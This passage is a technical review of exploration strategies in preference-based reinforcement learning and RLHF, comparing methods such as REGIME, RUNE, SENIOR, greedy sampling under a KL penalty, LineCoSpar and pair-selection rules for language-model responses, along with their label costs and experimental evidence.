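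Unlike the guarantee for Dueling Posterior Sampling, this one holds from the first round and doesn't require trajectory features to be sums over the steps. A feature could therefore record the worst moment of a handover. But the algorithm has to search over pairs of policies. Even if policies depend only on the current state and the step number, the example has 2¹²⁰ deterministic policies, or about 10³⁶. Dueling Posterior Sampling avoids this search by solving two ordinary planning problems per round.

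### Gathering trajectories before asking for labels

Both algorithms need a person to compare each pair of trajectories before they continue, so someone has to be available throughout training. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) separates exploring the environment from collecting preferences. Its algorithm, REGIME, first learns the dynamics without any labels. It then selects pairs of policies one at a time, choosing the pair whose expected features differ most in directions that earlier pairs don't cover. It runs all the pairs, sends the resulting trajectories to raters together, fits the utilities and calculates a final policy.

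This works because the uncertainty width for a pair of trajectories depends on their features, not on which one won, so the algorithm can choose useful comparisons before any results are in. The raters can also work in parallel, and a designer can reuse the same trajectories to learn a different set of preferences.

To get within ε of the best policy, REGIME needs a number of labels proportional to $\kappa^2 d^2/\epsilon^2$, where κ is the saturation factor. Zhan and colleagues compare this with Dueling RL, which needs about $(S^2Ad + \kappa^2d^2)/\epsilon^2$ labels because it collects one for every pair of trajectories. REGIME needs about as many trajectories but leaves most of them unlabelled.

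This saving depends heavily on the range of utilities. The table below uses 1,000 states, ten actions and ten features, and leaves out constants and the factor of 1/ε².

| Largest utility gap | Labels for Dueling RL | Labels for REGIME |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 million | 9,000 |
| 5 | 102 million | 2.3 million |
| 10 | 49 billion | 49 billion |

When the range is small, Dueling RL collects nearly all of its labels as a side effect of learning the dynamics, and REGIME avoids collecting them. Separating the two kinds of exploration saves almost no labels when the range is large, because most of them are then used to measure preferences near the flat end of the logistic curve.

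Zhan and colleagues reduce this problem by asking raters to compare two actions in the same state instead of two whole trajectories. One poor action often makes little difference if the robot acts well afterwards, so the gaps tend to be smaller. Reducing the largest gap from 10 to 1 lowers the saturation factor from about 22,000 to 5. However, the rater has to judge how each action would turn out if the robot acted perfectly afterwards, which seems much harder than comparing two finished handovers.

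REGIME suits a robot that can practise easily and whose raters only watch recordings. It isn't designed to keep regret low while it learns. Because it chooses all its comparisons before collecting any answers, it may use many comparisons on behaviour that a few early answers would have ruled out.

### Rewarding disagreement between reward models

The algorithms above come with proofs, but most of them need a short list of states or features. Researchers working with neural networks have instead changed the reward that the robot receives during practice. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) introduced RUNE, which trains three reward models on the same labels from different random starting points. The robot's reward for an action is the average of their predictions plus a small multiple of their standard deviation.

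Suppose all three models predict 0.5 for one action, while for another they predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.87. The averages are 0.50 and 0.49. With RUNE's starting multiplier of 0.05, adding the bonus for disagreement brings the totals to 0.500 and 0.506, so the robot favours the second action. At this setting, the bonus only changes the choice between actions with similar average predictions. The multiplier also shrinks during training, halving about every 6,900 steps at the middle of the three decay rates the researchers tried.

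Liang and colleagues added RUNE to PEBBLE, an algorithm that first practises without labels by seeking out varied states, then alternates between questions and policy updates. They tested the combination on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. A scripted teacher answered each question by comparing the true rewards of two short clips, so it made no mistakes. They reported success rates averaged over five runs.

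| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE | PEBBLE with twice the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Close | 500 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Window Close | 500 | 86% | 99% | 94% |
| Door Open | 2,000 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 64% | 80% | 66% |
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 94% | 99% | 98% |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 80% | 90% | 80% |

On every task, RUNE with half the labels did at least as well as PEBBLE with all of them. But the difference on some tasks may come from a single run. PEBBLE's 80% on Door Close has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give. The researchers also tuned RUNE's decay rate and reported the best result, while PEBBLE has no such setting.

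The robot learned faster with RUNE than with three other bonuses, which reward it for reaching unfamiliar states or finding transitions it can't predict. Those bonuses also helped PEBBLE, so some of the benefit seems to come from seeing more of the environment, whatever the person wants. RUNE's advantage over them suggests that it also helps to explore where the person's preferences are still unclear.

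### Better questions or better coverage

With or without RUNE, PEBBLE asks about clips on which the reward models disagree. The improvement therefore came from the robot's behaviour, which changed the experience it trained on and the clips available to ask about. In the Door Open task, the reward models trained with RUNE also ended up closer to the true reward.

In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) change both the questions and the exploration. To select questions, their method looks for pairs of clips in which the arm moves a lot, then keeps the pairs in which it moves in different directions. They argue that selecting by uncertainty alone can lead to clips in which the arm hardly moves, which a person can't judge reliably.

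To explore, SENIOR gives the robot a bonus for visiting positions that are common in the preference data but rare in its recent experience. If two positions are equally common in the preference data, one that the robot has visited a quarter as often as the other gets four times the score before rescaling. Unlike RUNE's bonus, SENIOR's doesn't lead the robot towards positions far from every labelled clip, because their density in the preference data is close to zero. SENIOR therefore depends on PEBBLE's early practice, or on chance, to discover entirely new behaviour.

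Ni and colleagues tested SENIOR on six Meta-World tasks that involve doors, windows and a handle. These are the average success rates after a million steps, with five runs per task:

| Method | Change from PEBBLE | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | None | 53% |
| QPA | Asks about recent behaviour and trains on it more often | 53% |
| RUNE | Adds a bonus for uncertain rewards | 60% |
| SENIOR | Changes both question selection and exploration | 86% |

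The researchers also added SENIOR to MRN, a method that adjusts the reward model according to how well the resulting value estimates fit the labels. MRN succeeded 54% of the time alone, 70% with RUNE, and 97% with SENIOR.

PEBBLE and RUNE succeeded much less often in Ni and colleagues' experiments than in the 2022 experiments on some of the same tasks. RUNE opened the door 100% of the time with 2,000 labels in the earlier study and 60% of the time in the later one. Ni and colleagues describe their label budgets as smaller, which probably explains much of the difference. They also varied the budget on two of the tasks, using as few as 150 labels in total.

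Better coverage clearly helps in these results, since RUNE improves both PEBBLE and MRN without changing how questions are selected. The evidence that better questions help is weaker. QPA's average is no higher than PEBBLE's, although it did much better on Handle Press and much worse on Window Close. SENIOR's larger gain could come from its questions, its different exploration bonus or the combination, and comparing success rates can't separate these effects.

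Ni and colleagues expect people to make fewer mistakes on SENIOR's questions because the clips are easy to compare. The simulations also can't show this benefit, since the scripted teacher always picks the clip with the higher reward, however similar the two look. If SENIOR's questions did help in these simulations, it was because the answers were more informative, not more accurate.

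## When random variation is preferred to directed exploration

RUNE and SENIOR reward a robot for seeking out useful experience, but most systems that Wirth and colleagues surveyed rely on random variation alone. They write that directed methods usually work better when a policy has few parameters. They also warn that these methods scale poorly, but they cite no experiment to support this, and some possible reasons for poor scaling are much stronger than others.

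### The cost of searching and storing

Suppose an exoskeleton has six settings with ten possible values each. That makes a million gaits and about 500 billion pairs. An algorithm that looks for the most uncertain pair, like MaxInP, may have to check nearly all the pairs early in a run, when most options still look promising. At a billion pairs per second, this takes more than eight minutes per duel, while the user waits. A random method picks two gaits immediately, without listing the others.

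But a directed method can avoid searching every pair by always using the current favourite as one of the two options. It then has only a million opponents to check, which takes a thousandth of a second at the same speed. Each new setting still multiplies the number of opponents by ten, so with 15 settings even this shorter search would take more than 11 days.

Storing the uncertainty takes little memory in a linear model. With 4,096 features, the matrix V has about 17 million entries, which take up 67 megabytes at four bytes each. This is tiny compared with the memory needed for a language model with billions of weights. Storage becomes an obstacle to directed exploration if the learner tracks uncertainty about every weight in a network, or if it uses a Gaussian process that relates every option to every other, which requires a trillion entries for a million gaits.

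*Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports this limit in an earlier algorithm, CoSpar, which updates its estimates for every gait after each comparison. With four settings, the person in the exoskeleton had to wait inconveniently long between trials, and with five or more the calculation was intractable. The paper that introduced CoSpar, *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization* (2019), had predicted that larger sets of gait parameters would need different techniques.

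### Optimism about strange options

Confidence margins also widen as the number of features, d, grows, and faster computers don't prevent this. In the proof for MaxInP, the margin for a pair is its uncertainty width multiplied by a factor that grows with √d. The width also shrinks more slowly when there are more directions to test.

Suppose a learner has run 1,000 duels between options that differ by one unit, with the differences spread evenly over all directions. If λ is 1 and the multiplier is exactly √d, the margins for another pair that differs by one unit are:

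| Features | Width | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 3.0 |
| 4,096 | 0.90 | 57 |

With a utility gap of only 3, the better option wins 95% of duels, so a margin of 57 far exceeds any plausible estimate. The learner would in effect ignore what it has learned and choose whichever option differs most from those it has tried. If the options were texts, it would probably choose garbled ones.

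With random variation, the learner doesn't seek out these options, but it still has to estimate 4,096 weights from 1,000 verdicts. The example also makes directed exploration look worse than it usually is. Real options tend to differ mainly in a few directions, so the relevant widths shrink faster. Designers can also choose a much smaller multiplier than the proofs require, although the theoretical guarantee then no longer applies.

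### Random questions in early deep learning

A directed method can also fail because its uncertainty estimates are wrong. The best-known evidence comes from two older studies of deep reinforcement learning that tested how to choose questions for the rater.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari game players on comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. To choose which pairs of clips to have labeled, they drew ten times as many as they needed and kept those on which three reward models disagreed most. They compared this rule with choosing pairs at random, using 700 simulated labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement gave worse results. They called this measure of uncertainty a crude approximation.

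A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found that choosing clips with the same kind of estimate worked no better than choosing them at random and slowed down the updates to the reward model, so they chose their clips at random.

Part of the problem may have been the small number of models. If their predictions for a pair are normally distributed, a variance calculated from three predictions has a standard error as large as the true variance. If the true variance for one pair is twice that for another, three models will rank the two pairs correctly by variance only two-thirds of the time. Thirty models would do so about 97% of the time, but would take ten times as much computation to train. Models that share a design and much of their training data can also make the same wrong prediction, and adding more of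 them doesn't fix that.

These results don't show that random exploration is good enough in general. Both studies chose questions from clips that the current policy had produced, so even random questions covered its latest behavior as it improved. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the labels at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the same rally going indefinitely.

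Labels were also cheap in these experiments. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing, so even a perfect selection rule couldn't have saved much money. RUNE later got good results with only three reward models, so a noisy estimate of uncertainty can still be useful. The 2017 and 2018 findings are a good reason to include random selection in any comparison, but they are weak evidence about newer ways of estimating uncertainty.

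### How a closeness penalty keeps a policy exploring

A more recent argument for randomness comes from the way developers train language models. They usually penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, which is typically the same model before preference training. The policy π maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r(a)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where r(a) is the reward for response a. The KL term is the average logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference model's. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The best policy has an exact formula:

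$$\pi(a) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Z is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $e^{r/\beta}$ lies between 1 and $e^{1/\beta}$, and so does its average, Z. The policy can therefore raise or lower the probability of any response by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. This coverage factor is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1. The limit applies even if the learner's reward estimates are completely wrong, as long as they stay between 0 and 1.

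Suppose the reference model gives a particular response 10% of the time, and the learner mistakenly rates it 0 and every other response 1.

| β | Coverage factor | Chance of the response under this mistake | Average wait to see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 3.9% | 25 samples |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 1.5% | 68 samples |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.07% | 1,300 samples |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 0.0005% | 200,000 samples |

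With a strong penalty, the learner soon encounters the response again and can correct its mistake without having to estimate its own uncertainty.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a regret guarantee for greedy sampling. The method is called greedy because it adds no bonus for uncertainty, although its policy is random. In each round, the algorithm fits a reward function to all the comparisons so far and calculates the best policy as if that function were correct. It then samples one response from this policy and another from the reference model, and receives a judgment of which is better. Its regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, as it does for optimistic methods.

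The response from the reference model provides part of the exploration, but the regret doesn't count that response. This makes sense when paid raters compare the responses. In a live service where users read both, the response from the reference model would never improve, so regret averaged over the two responses would keep growing at a steady rate.

### Removing the dependence on dimension

The guarantee from Wu and colleagues still grows with the eluder dimension of the class of reward functions. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) removes this dependence for learners that receive either scores or comparisons.

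Their proof for scores first shows that small errors in the estimated rewards do little harm under the penalised objective, because the regret in a round is at most 1/β times the average squared error. The estimate has to fit the data from all earlier rounds, so its total squared error under the earlier policies stays below a limit that grows only logarithmically. Each policy is within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference model, so any two policies are within a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$ of each other. An estimate that is accurate under the earlier policies must therefore also be fairly accurate under the next one. The average squared error in round t is at most about $e^{2/\beta}/t$, and summing over T rounds gives $e^{2/\beta}\log T$.

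This proof doesn't depend on how many directions the features have. That answers the earlier objection about wide margins, as long as the penalty is strong. In contrast, the bounds for upper-confidence-bound methods grow with the eluder dimension but don't contain the exponential factor.

Wang and colleagues compare the two kinds of bound. Ignoring constants, greedy sampling has the better one when $e^{2/\beta}\log T$ is smaller than the eluder dimension. For 10,000 rounds, the dimension must be above about 70 when β is 1, 500 when β is 0.5, and 4 billion when β is 0.1. But each round can add at most 1 to the eluder dimension as they define it, so it can't exceed 10,000 here. Greedy sampling therefore can't have the better bound over 10,000 rounds once β falls below about 0.29.

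These results don't predict the regret of a real system very well. With 1,000 candidate reward functions, a 5% chance of failure and β at 1, the constants in the proof for scores keep the bound above the maximum possible regret until about round 360,000. With β at 0.1, the bound stays above that maximum for on the order of a quadrillion rounds.

The exact formula for the best policy is specific to the KL penalty. Lee and colleagues show that greedy sampling can also keep regret growing slowly with a broad family of other penalties. However, they assume that the features of the available options cover every direction well enough, and their regret bound grows with the fourth power of the number of features. Some of these penalties favour policies that drop most responses altogether, so the penalty alone no longer guarantees that the learner will see those responses again. For problems with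 many features, they analyse a different algorithm that explores first and then commits.

### Small tests of greedy sampling

The experiments behind this theory are very small. Wu and colleagues simulated comparisons between six fixed options with β = 1 and found that greedy sampling and optimism learned at similar rates. Greedy sampling had slightly higher regret as the run went on, even though β = 1 is a fairly strong penalty.

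Wang and colleagues varied β between 2 and 0.0005 in a problem with three contexts, three options and five candidate reward functions. They ran each method for 5,000 rounds and averaged the results over ten runs. Greedy sampling had much lower regret than the method with an explicit bonus when the penalty was strong or moderate. When the penalty was weak enough, the greedy policy often stayed with a poor option, and the method with the bonus had lower regret.

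The two studies' results differ somewhat for strong penalties. This isn't surprising, since the studies used different kinds of feedback and different bonuses, and the size of the bonus probably affects the result a lot. In both, a designer who uses a strong penalty loses little by leaving out the bonus. Neither study tested a language model.

### What the penalty gives up

Regret in these papers measures the shortfall from the best *penalised* policy, which may rarely give the best response. Suppose one response has a reward of 1 but the reference model produces it only once in 10,000 samples, and every other response has a reward of 0.5. With β at 1, even the best penalised policy gives the top response just 0.016% of the time, so a learner can have almost no regret without ever discovering that response.

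The ideal policy gives the response 1.5% of the time when β is 0.1 and 69% of the time when β is 0.05. The response is well worth finding when β is 0.05, but the coverage factor has grown to about 485 million, and the theory no longer gives a useful guarantee that random variation will be enough. So greedy sampling works under a strong penalty partly because the penalty makes rare responses hardly worth looking for.

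The coverage factor depends on the range of the rewards as well as on β. If rewards run from 0 to 10 and β is 1, the factor is 22,000, the same as when they run from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1. A designer therefore can't tell from β alone how much exploration a penalty provides.

### Behaviour that random attempts rarely produce

A robot that has to make 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions, will succeed by chance about once in a million attempts. At ten attempts a minute, the first success takes 73 days on average. If the robot could tell when it made a wrong choice and repeat the choices that had worked, it would need at most 21 attempts.

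People can provide some of this information by preferring attempts that get further, even if all of them fail. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the racing game Enduro, in which a player that acts at random rarely passes another car. Human raters tended to reward any progress towards passing one. The player trained on their preferences did better than one trained by a similar algorithm on the game's own score.

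*Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration* (2024) tests LOPE, a method that uses preferences to guide exploration, in a grid world with a hidden treasure. Without this guidance, LOPE never found the treasure. With guidance but no separate step for improving the policy, it found the treasure but learned the best route slowly.

Preferences can't help if every attempt fails in the same way. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine Atari games, including three chosen because they are hard to explore. The agents usually took the action that looked best and sometimes a random one. In two of the hard games, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they made no progress from preferences alone, even with 6,800 labels. In the third, Hero, extra labels didn't improve performance.

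These experiments used a simulated rater that compares game scores. It has no preference between two clips in which the player scores no points, whereas a person might notice that one player got closer to a key. Human raters might therefore have done somewhat better. But the researchers also point out that a person can't tell the learner much by comparing clips that are all alike.

Demonstrations largely solved the problem in these games. Ibarz and colleagues first trained the players to imitate a person, then improved them with preferences. A fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, was enough for a significant improvement. In Q\*bert, players with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than players with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. When a behaviour takes many steps to reach, one demonstration can help more than thousands of comparisons.

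The same arithmetic applies to samples from a language model. If the model gives a good response with probability 0.01, that response appears among 16 samples 15% of the time. If the probability is 0.0001, it appears only 0.16% of the time. When it doesn't appear, choosing carefully among the 16 samples can't help. A designer needs about 300 samples in the first case and 30,000 in the second to have a 95% chance of seeing the response at least once.

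### One random line at a time

Tucker and colleagues combined the two approaches in LineCoSpar, an algorithm for finding a comfortable gait for someone wearing an exoskeleton. It chooses where to search at random but uses its uncertainty to decide what to try there. Each trial has these steps:

1. Find the gait with the highest estimated utility so far, and draw a line through it in a random direction. Moving along the line might lengthen the step, shorten its duration and tilt the pelvis at the same time.
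2. Update a Gaussian process for a set of evenly spaced gaits on this line and all the gaits from earlier feedback.
3. Draw one plausible utility function from the Gaussian process, as in Thompson sampling, and have the user walk with the gait that this function rates highest.
4. Ask whether the user prefers this gait to the previous one. The user can also suggest a change, such as a longer step, and the algorithm records the changed gait as better than the original.

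With ten gaits on each line, the algorithm considers at most 68 gaits in the thirtieth trial, compared with a million on the full grid, and the matrix that relates them has fewer than 5,000 entries instead of a trillion. The number of gaits considered depends on the number of trials, not the number of settings. The search also stays close to gaits that the user is known to like, because each line passes through the current favourite.

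The researchers tested it with six able-bodied volunteers who had never used an exoskeleton. It adjusted six settings: the length, duration, width and height of each step, and two angles of the pelvis. Each volunteer did 30 trials in about an hour, which gave at most 29 comparisons and 30 suggestions. The researchers then compared each person's predicted best gait with four random ones, without telling the volunteers. Four volunteers preferred the predicted gait every time, one preferred it three times out of four, and one only once.

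In total, the predicted gaits won 20 of 24 comparisons. If they had been no better than random gaits, a result this good would occur less than once in a thousand experiments, assuming the comparisons were independent. Tucker and colleagues have therefore shown that the algorithm learned something about these users.

It is less clear that the algorithm learned more than a random search would have. A volunteer could instead have tried 30 random gaits, comparing each new one with the favourite so far and keeping the better one. This would also take 29 comparisons, and if the volunteer's answers were perfectly consistent, the final gait would beat a new random one 97% of the time on average. Real answers are noisy, so the actual figure would be lower, perhaps much lower. The experiment had no random-search group, so we can't tell whether the algorithm did better.

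The simulations don't settle the question either. On a test problem with three settings, LineCoSpar found good options faster than CoSpar, but it also used a different curve to convert utility gaps into win rates, which may explain part of the improvement. On 100 artificial utility functions with six settings, LineCoSpar reached high values after about 20 trials when the simulated user also suggested improvements. The researchers didn't compare it with any other method at that size because they knew of no similar one that could run.

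Random lines probably wouldn't work as well with thousands of settings. If only one of d settings matters, a step of length 1 in a random direction typically changes it by about 1/√d, which is 0.41 with six settings but only 0.03 with a thousand. A designer with that many settings would need a way to choose directions that are more likely to matter.

### Conditions for each approach

Directed exploration is better when a person's time is the main constraint and a few meaningful features describe the options. An exoskeleton user who can manage 30 trials in an hour shouldn't use many of them on gaits that earlier answers have ruled out. Directed exploration is also better when the closeness penalty is weak, because a policy that has narrowed to a few responses may take hundreds of thousands of samples to return to a good one that it wrongly made unlikely.

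Random variation is a sensible default when a strong penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model that already produces good responses fairly often. It also makes sense when labels cost little compared with computing, or when nobody has checked that choosing questions by estimated uncertainty works better than choosing them at random. In these cases, an exploration bonus adds work and another setting to tune, probably for little benefit.

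When there are too many options to search but each one is easy to generate, a designer can follow LineCoSpar and generate a small random set, then use uncertainty to choose from it. This works only if the random set contains an option worth choosing.

A rough calculation can show whether random variation is likely to produce the desired behaviour. The designer multiplies the chance that one attempt produces it by the number of attempts the project can make. If the result is 3, the behaviour has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once, and if it is 0.1, the chance is about 10%. If the result is that low, the designer should change what the system produces, through demonstrations, a bonus for new experience or a better reference model, before collecting more comparisons.

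## Choosing which responses of a language model to compare

A developer who trains a language model on preferences can treat each prompt as the context and two of the model's responses as the options in a duel. The developer can generate as many responses as computing time allows, but a rater usually compares only two. Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs, so the developer needs a rule for choosing one. No rule helps if every response is poor, but when some are good, how useful a label is depends largely on which pair the rater compares.

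### Disagreement and close calls

Several of the rules use an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same labels from different random starting points, like the three in RUNE. These rules estimate epistemic uncertainty from the spread of the models' predictions.

Suppose five reward models each predict the chance that one response beats another. For two paraphrases of the same answer, all five predict 0.5. For two answers with different content, they predict 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so the rater's verdict on either pair has one bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin flip.

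A label on the paraphrases gives the learner no information, because all five models predict an even split among raters and either result would leave their weights unchanged. On the other pair, a win for the first response raises the combined weight of the two models that predicted 0.9 from 40% to 72%. The expected information gain is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the separate predictions. For this pair, the average prediction is 0.5, which has an uncertainty of 1 bit. A prediction of 0.1 or 0.9 has an uncertainty of only 0.47 bits, and the average across the five models is 0.58 bits, so the expected gain is about 0.42 bits.

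A learner with a single reward model can't tell these two pairs apart, since it sees only a prediction of 0.5 for each.

### Four rules for choosing a pair

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compares four selection rules. The following made-up utilities for five candidate responses show how the rules differ.

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Model 5 | Average |
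|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| B | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| D | 0 | −2.2 | 0 | −2.2 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| E | −2.2 | 0 | −2.2 | 0 | −1.1 | −1.1 |

Passive sampling draws one response from the policy, then keeps drawing a second until it differs from the first. It doesn't use a reward model. If the policy is equally likely to produce any of the five responses, each of the ten pairs comes up a tenth of the time. Dwaracherla and colleagues describe passive sampling as the usual practice in RLHF.

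Boltzmann sampling generates a candidate set, scores each response with one reward model, and draws two different responses with probabilities proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where r is the predicted reward. A lower temperature τ favours high scores more strongly. With the averages as scores and a temperature of 0.5, it compares A with B 97% of the time, although all the models already agree that A has a 55% chance of winning. C appears in only about 3% of pairs because its average is lower, even though one model rates it highest.

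Infomax picks the pair whose preference probability varies most across the models in the ensemble, as measured by variance. In the example, it picks D and E, for which the models predict the same 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 as before. The variance is 0.16, compared with 0.10 for the next-highest pair, B and C. A label on D and E would be informative, but it wouldn't help the learner find the best response, because every model rates both at least 3 below A.

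Double Thompson Sampling picks a model from the ensemble at random and takes the response that model ranks highest. It then keeps picking models at random until one ranks a different response highest, and takes that as the second response. If a fixed number of attempts fail, it chooses the second response at random. Model 1 ranks C highest and the others rank A highest, so the rule nearly always compares A with C. The label then helps show whether C should replace the current favourite. Unlike the original algorithm for short lists, this version never compares an option with itself.

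### The 2024 comparison

To test the rules, Dwaracherla and colleagues trained the reward model but not the language model. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, generated 100 candidate responses to each prompt, and one of the four rules selected two. A simulated rater using the much larger Gemini Pro sampled the winner with Bradley-Terry probabilities. The learner processed 32 prompts at a time. Its ensemble had ten small networks that took Gemini Nano's internal representation of each response as input.

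The researchers then used each learner's reward model to choose the best of 100 new responses to each of 2,048 prompts outside the training set. They measured how often the simulated rater preferred the chosen response to an ordinary one from Gemini Nano, and averaged the results over five runs.

Double Thompson Sampling achieved the highest win rate. With about 3,000 labels, it reached the level that passive sampling reached with 30,000. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind. The researchers suggest that it kept collecting information that didn't help identify good responses, as it does with D and E.

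Boltzmann sampling worked best at low temperatures and beat the other rules without an uncertainty estimate. A variant that always included the top-scoring response did no better. For one prompt, the researchers traced how the predictions changed during training. The simulated rater preferred Double Thompson Sampling's eventual choice to Boltzmann sampling's 57.5% of the time. Both learners favoured the wrong response at some point. Double Thompson Sampling, whose uncertainty estimate always allowed for the other response being better, eventually corrected the mistake, but Boltzmann sampling didn't.

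Infomax and Double Thompson Sampling used the same kind of ensemble, so these results show that the selection rule can matter as much as having an uncertainty estimate. But the candidates all came from one fixed model. In practice, the policy improves during training, and so do the responses available for comparison.

### Updating the policy after every batch

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, studied that situation at Google DeepMind, using a version of the Gemma model with nine billion parameters. Their method repeats these steps for each batch of 64 prompts:

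1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt. At each step, it samples the next piece of text from its five most likely continuations, which keeps the responses varied.
2. An ensemble of 100 reward models predicts the outcome of all 120 pairs for each prompt, and the method selects the pair with the largest variance, as infomax does.
3. A simulated rater picks the winner of each selected pair.
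4. The method updates the reward models with the new labels, then uses the main reward model's predictions to update the policy.

An ensemble of 100 complete models would take far too much computing power, so the reward models share one large network and differ only in small "heads" on top of it. Each head combines a small trainable network with a fixed one that has random weights. The fixed networks make the heads' predictions differ at first, and training brings the predictions together where there are labels. The extra networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

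In one of the researchers' examples, the model has to say whether a comment about getting water from vegetables is positive or negative. Among 16 responses, the pair with the smallest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the largest variance was "positive" and "Neutral."

The experiment compared four methods:

| Method | Source of the responses | Choice of pair | Policy updates |
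|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Original model | Random | After all labels are in |
| Periodic | Latest retrained policy | Random | Retrained every 25,600 labels |
| Online | Current policy | Random pair from 16 | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | Current policy | Largest variance among 16 | After every 64 labels |

Asghari and colleagues measured how often the simulated rater preferred each policy's responses to the original model's on 1,000 prompts kept out of training. The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline method's performance with 200,000. The prompts covered writing, coding, summarisation, maths and other subjects, so this saving doesn't come from one narrow task.

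### The affirmative nudge

Asghari and colleagues found that earlier online methods, which update the model continuously, improved for a while before their win rates collapsed. A developer can go back to a version from before the collapse or slow down the updates, but both approaches gave worse results than the researchers' solution, which they call an affirmative nudge.

In the policy update, each response in a pair gets a training signal equal to its predicted chance of winning minus one half. A positive signal makes the policy more likely to write the response again, and a negative signal makes it less likely. If the reward model gives the better response a 70% chance, the signals are +0.2 and −0.2. The nudge adds a small positive number ε to both:

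$$\text{signal} = p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

If ε is 0.05, for example, the signals become +0.25 and −0.15. Two equally good responses, which would otherwise have no effect, each get +0.05.

The researchers show that the nudge prevents the collapse in their experiments but don't explain why. One plausible reason is that a negative signal makes a response less likely without determining what replaces it, so some of the lost probability may go to worse text. The nudge makes the signals for each pair add up to more than zero, which favours the kind of text the policy already writes.

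The method also has a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference, but the reference is a running average of the policy's own recent versions instead of a fixed model. This average can move far from the original model over time, so the guarantee that a fixed reference keeps every response reasonably likely doesn't apply. This makes deliberate exploration more important.

### How much of the gain comes from choosing pairs

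The saving of more than a factor of ten combines the effects of updating the policy continuously and choosing which pairs to compare. The online method does only the first, so comparing it with the information-directed method isolates the effect of the second fairly well. The two methods also use different reward heads, but the researchers report that the more complex head didn't improve the other methods.

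Continuous updating alone does much better than offline training in their win-rate curves, and choosing pairs by variance adds another large improvement. However, they give the tenfold figure only for the two changes together, so a developer who already updates the policy continuously should expect a smaller saving from better pair selection.

Periodic retraining is a weak baseline for short runs because it produces its first new policy only after 25,600 labels. By then, the information-directed method has matched the result that offline training reaches with 200,000 labels.

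This experiment also simulated its raters, using a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The simulator chose winners with exactly the Bradley-Terry probabilities that the learner assumed. Asghari and colleagues argue that the results are likely to carry over to people because the simulator is much larger and more complex than the policy. But the simulator can't reproduce circular preferences. It also both provided the labels and judged the final policies, so a policy that learned to exploit its quirks would have scored well even if people disliked the responses. The researchers also say that they don't give enough detail for others to reproduce the results.

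They project that with a million labels their method would match offline training on a billion, a gain of 1,000 times. This is an extrapolation. They fitted a curve to each method's win rate w after n labels:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

The constants a and b differ between methods. If the gain is about 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million, the exponent b must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for the offline one. If it were 1.5 times as large, a gain of 10 at 20,000 labels would grow to only about 70 at a million. The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the number of labels in the experiment, using a formula in which both win rates keep rising towards 100%. In the 2024 experiment, every method's win rate levelled off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the limited capacity of the reward model. The tenfold saving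 in labels is therefore much better supported than the thousandfold one.

The 2026 experiment didn't include Double Thompson Sampling, although that method had beaten infomax in the group's earlier work. The variance rule may do better when the policy keeps improving, because fewer of the 16 candidates are poor responses like D and E. The larger ensemble could also help. Neither experiment tests these explanations, so it is unclear which rule works better with a changing policy.

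### Changing what the policy writes

All these rules choose from responses that the policy has already written. Another approach adds an exploration bonus to the policy's training so that it writes different responses.

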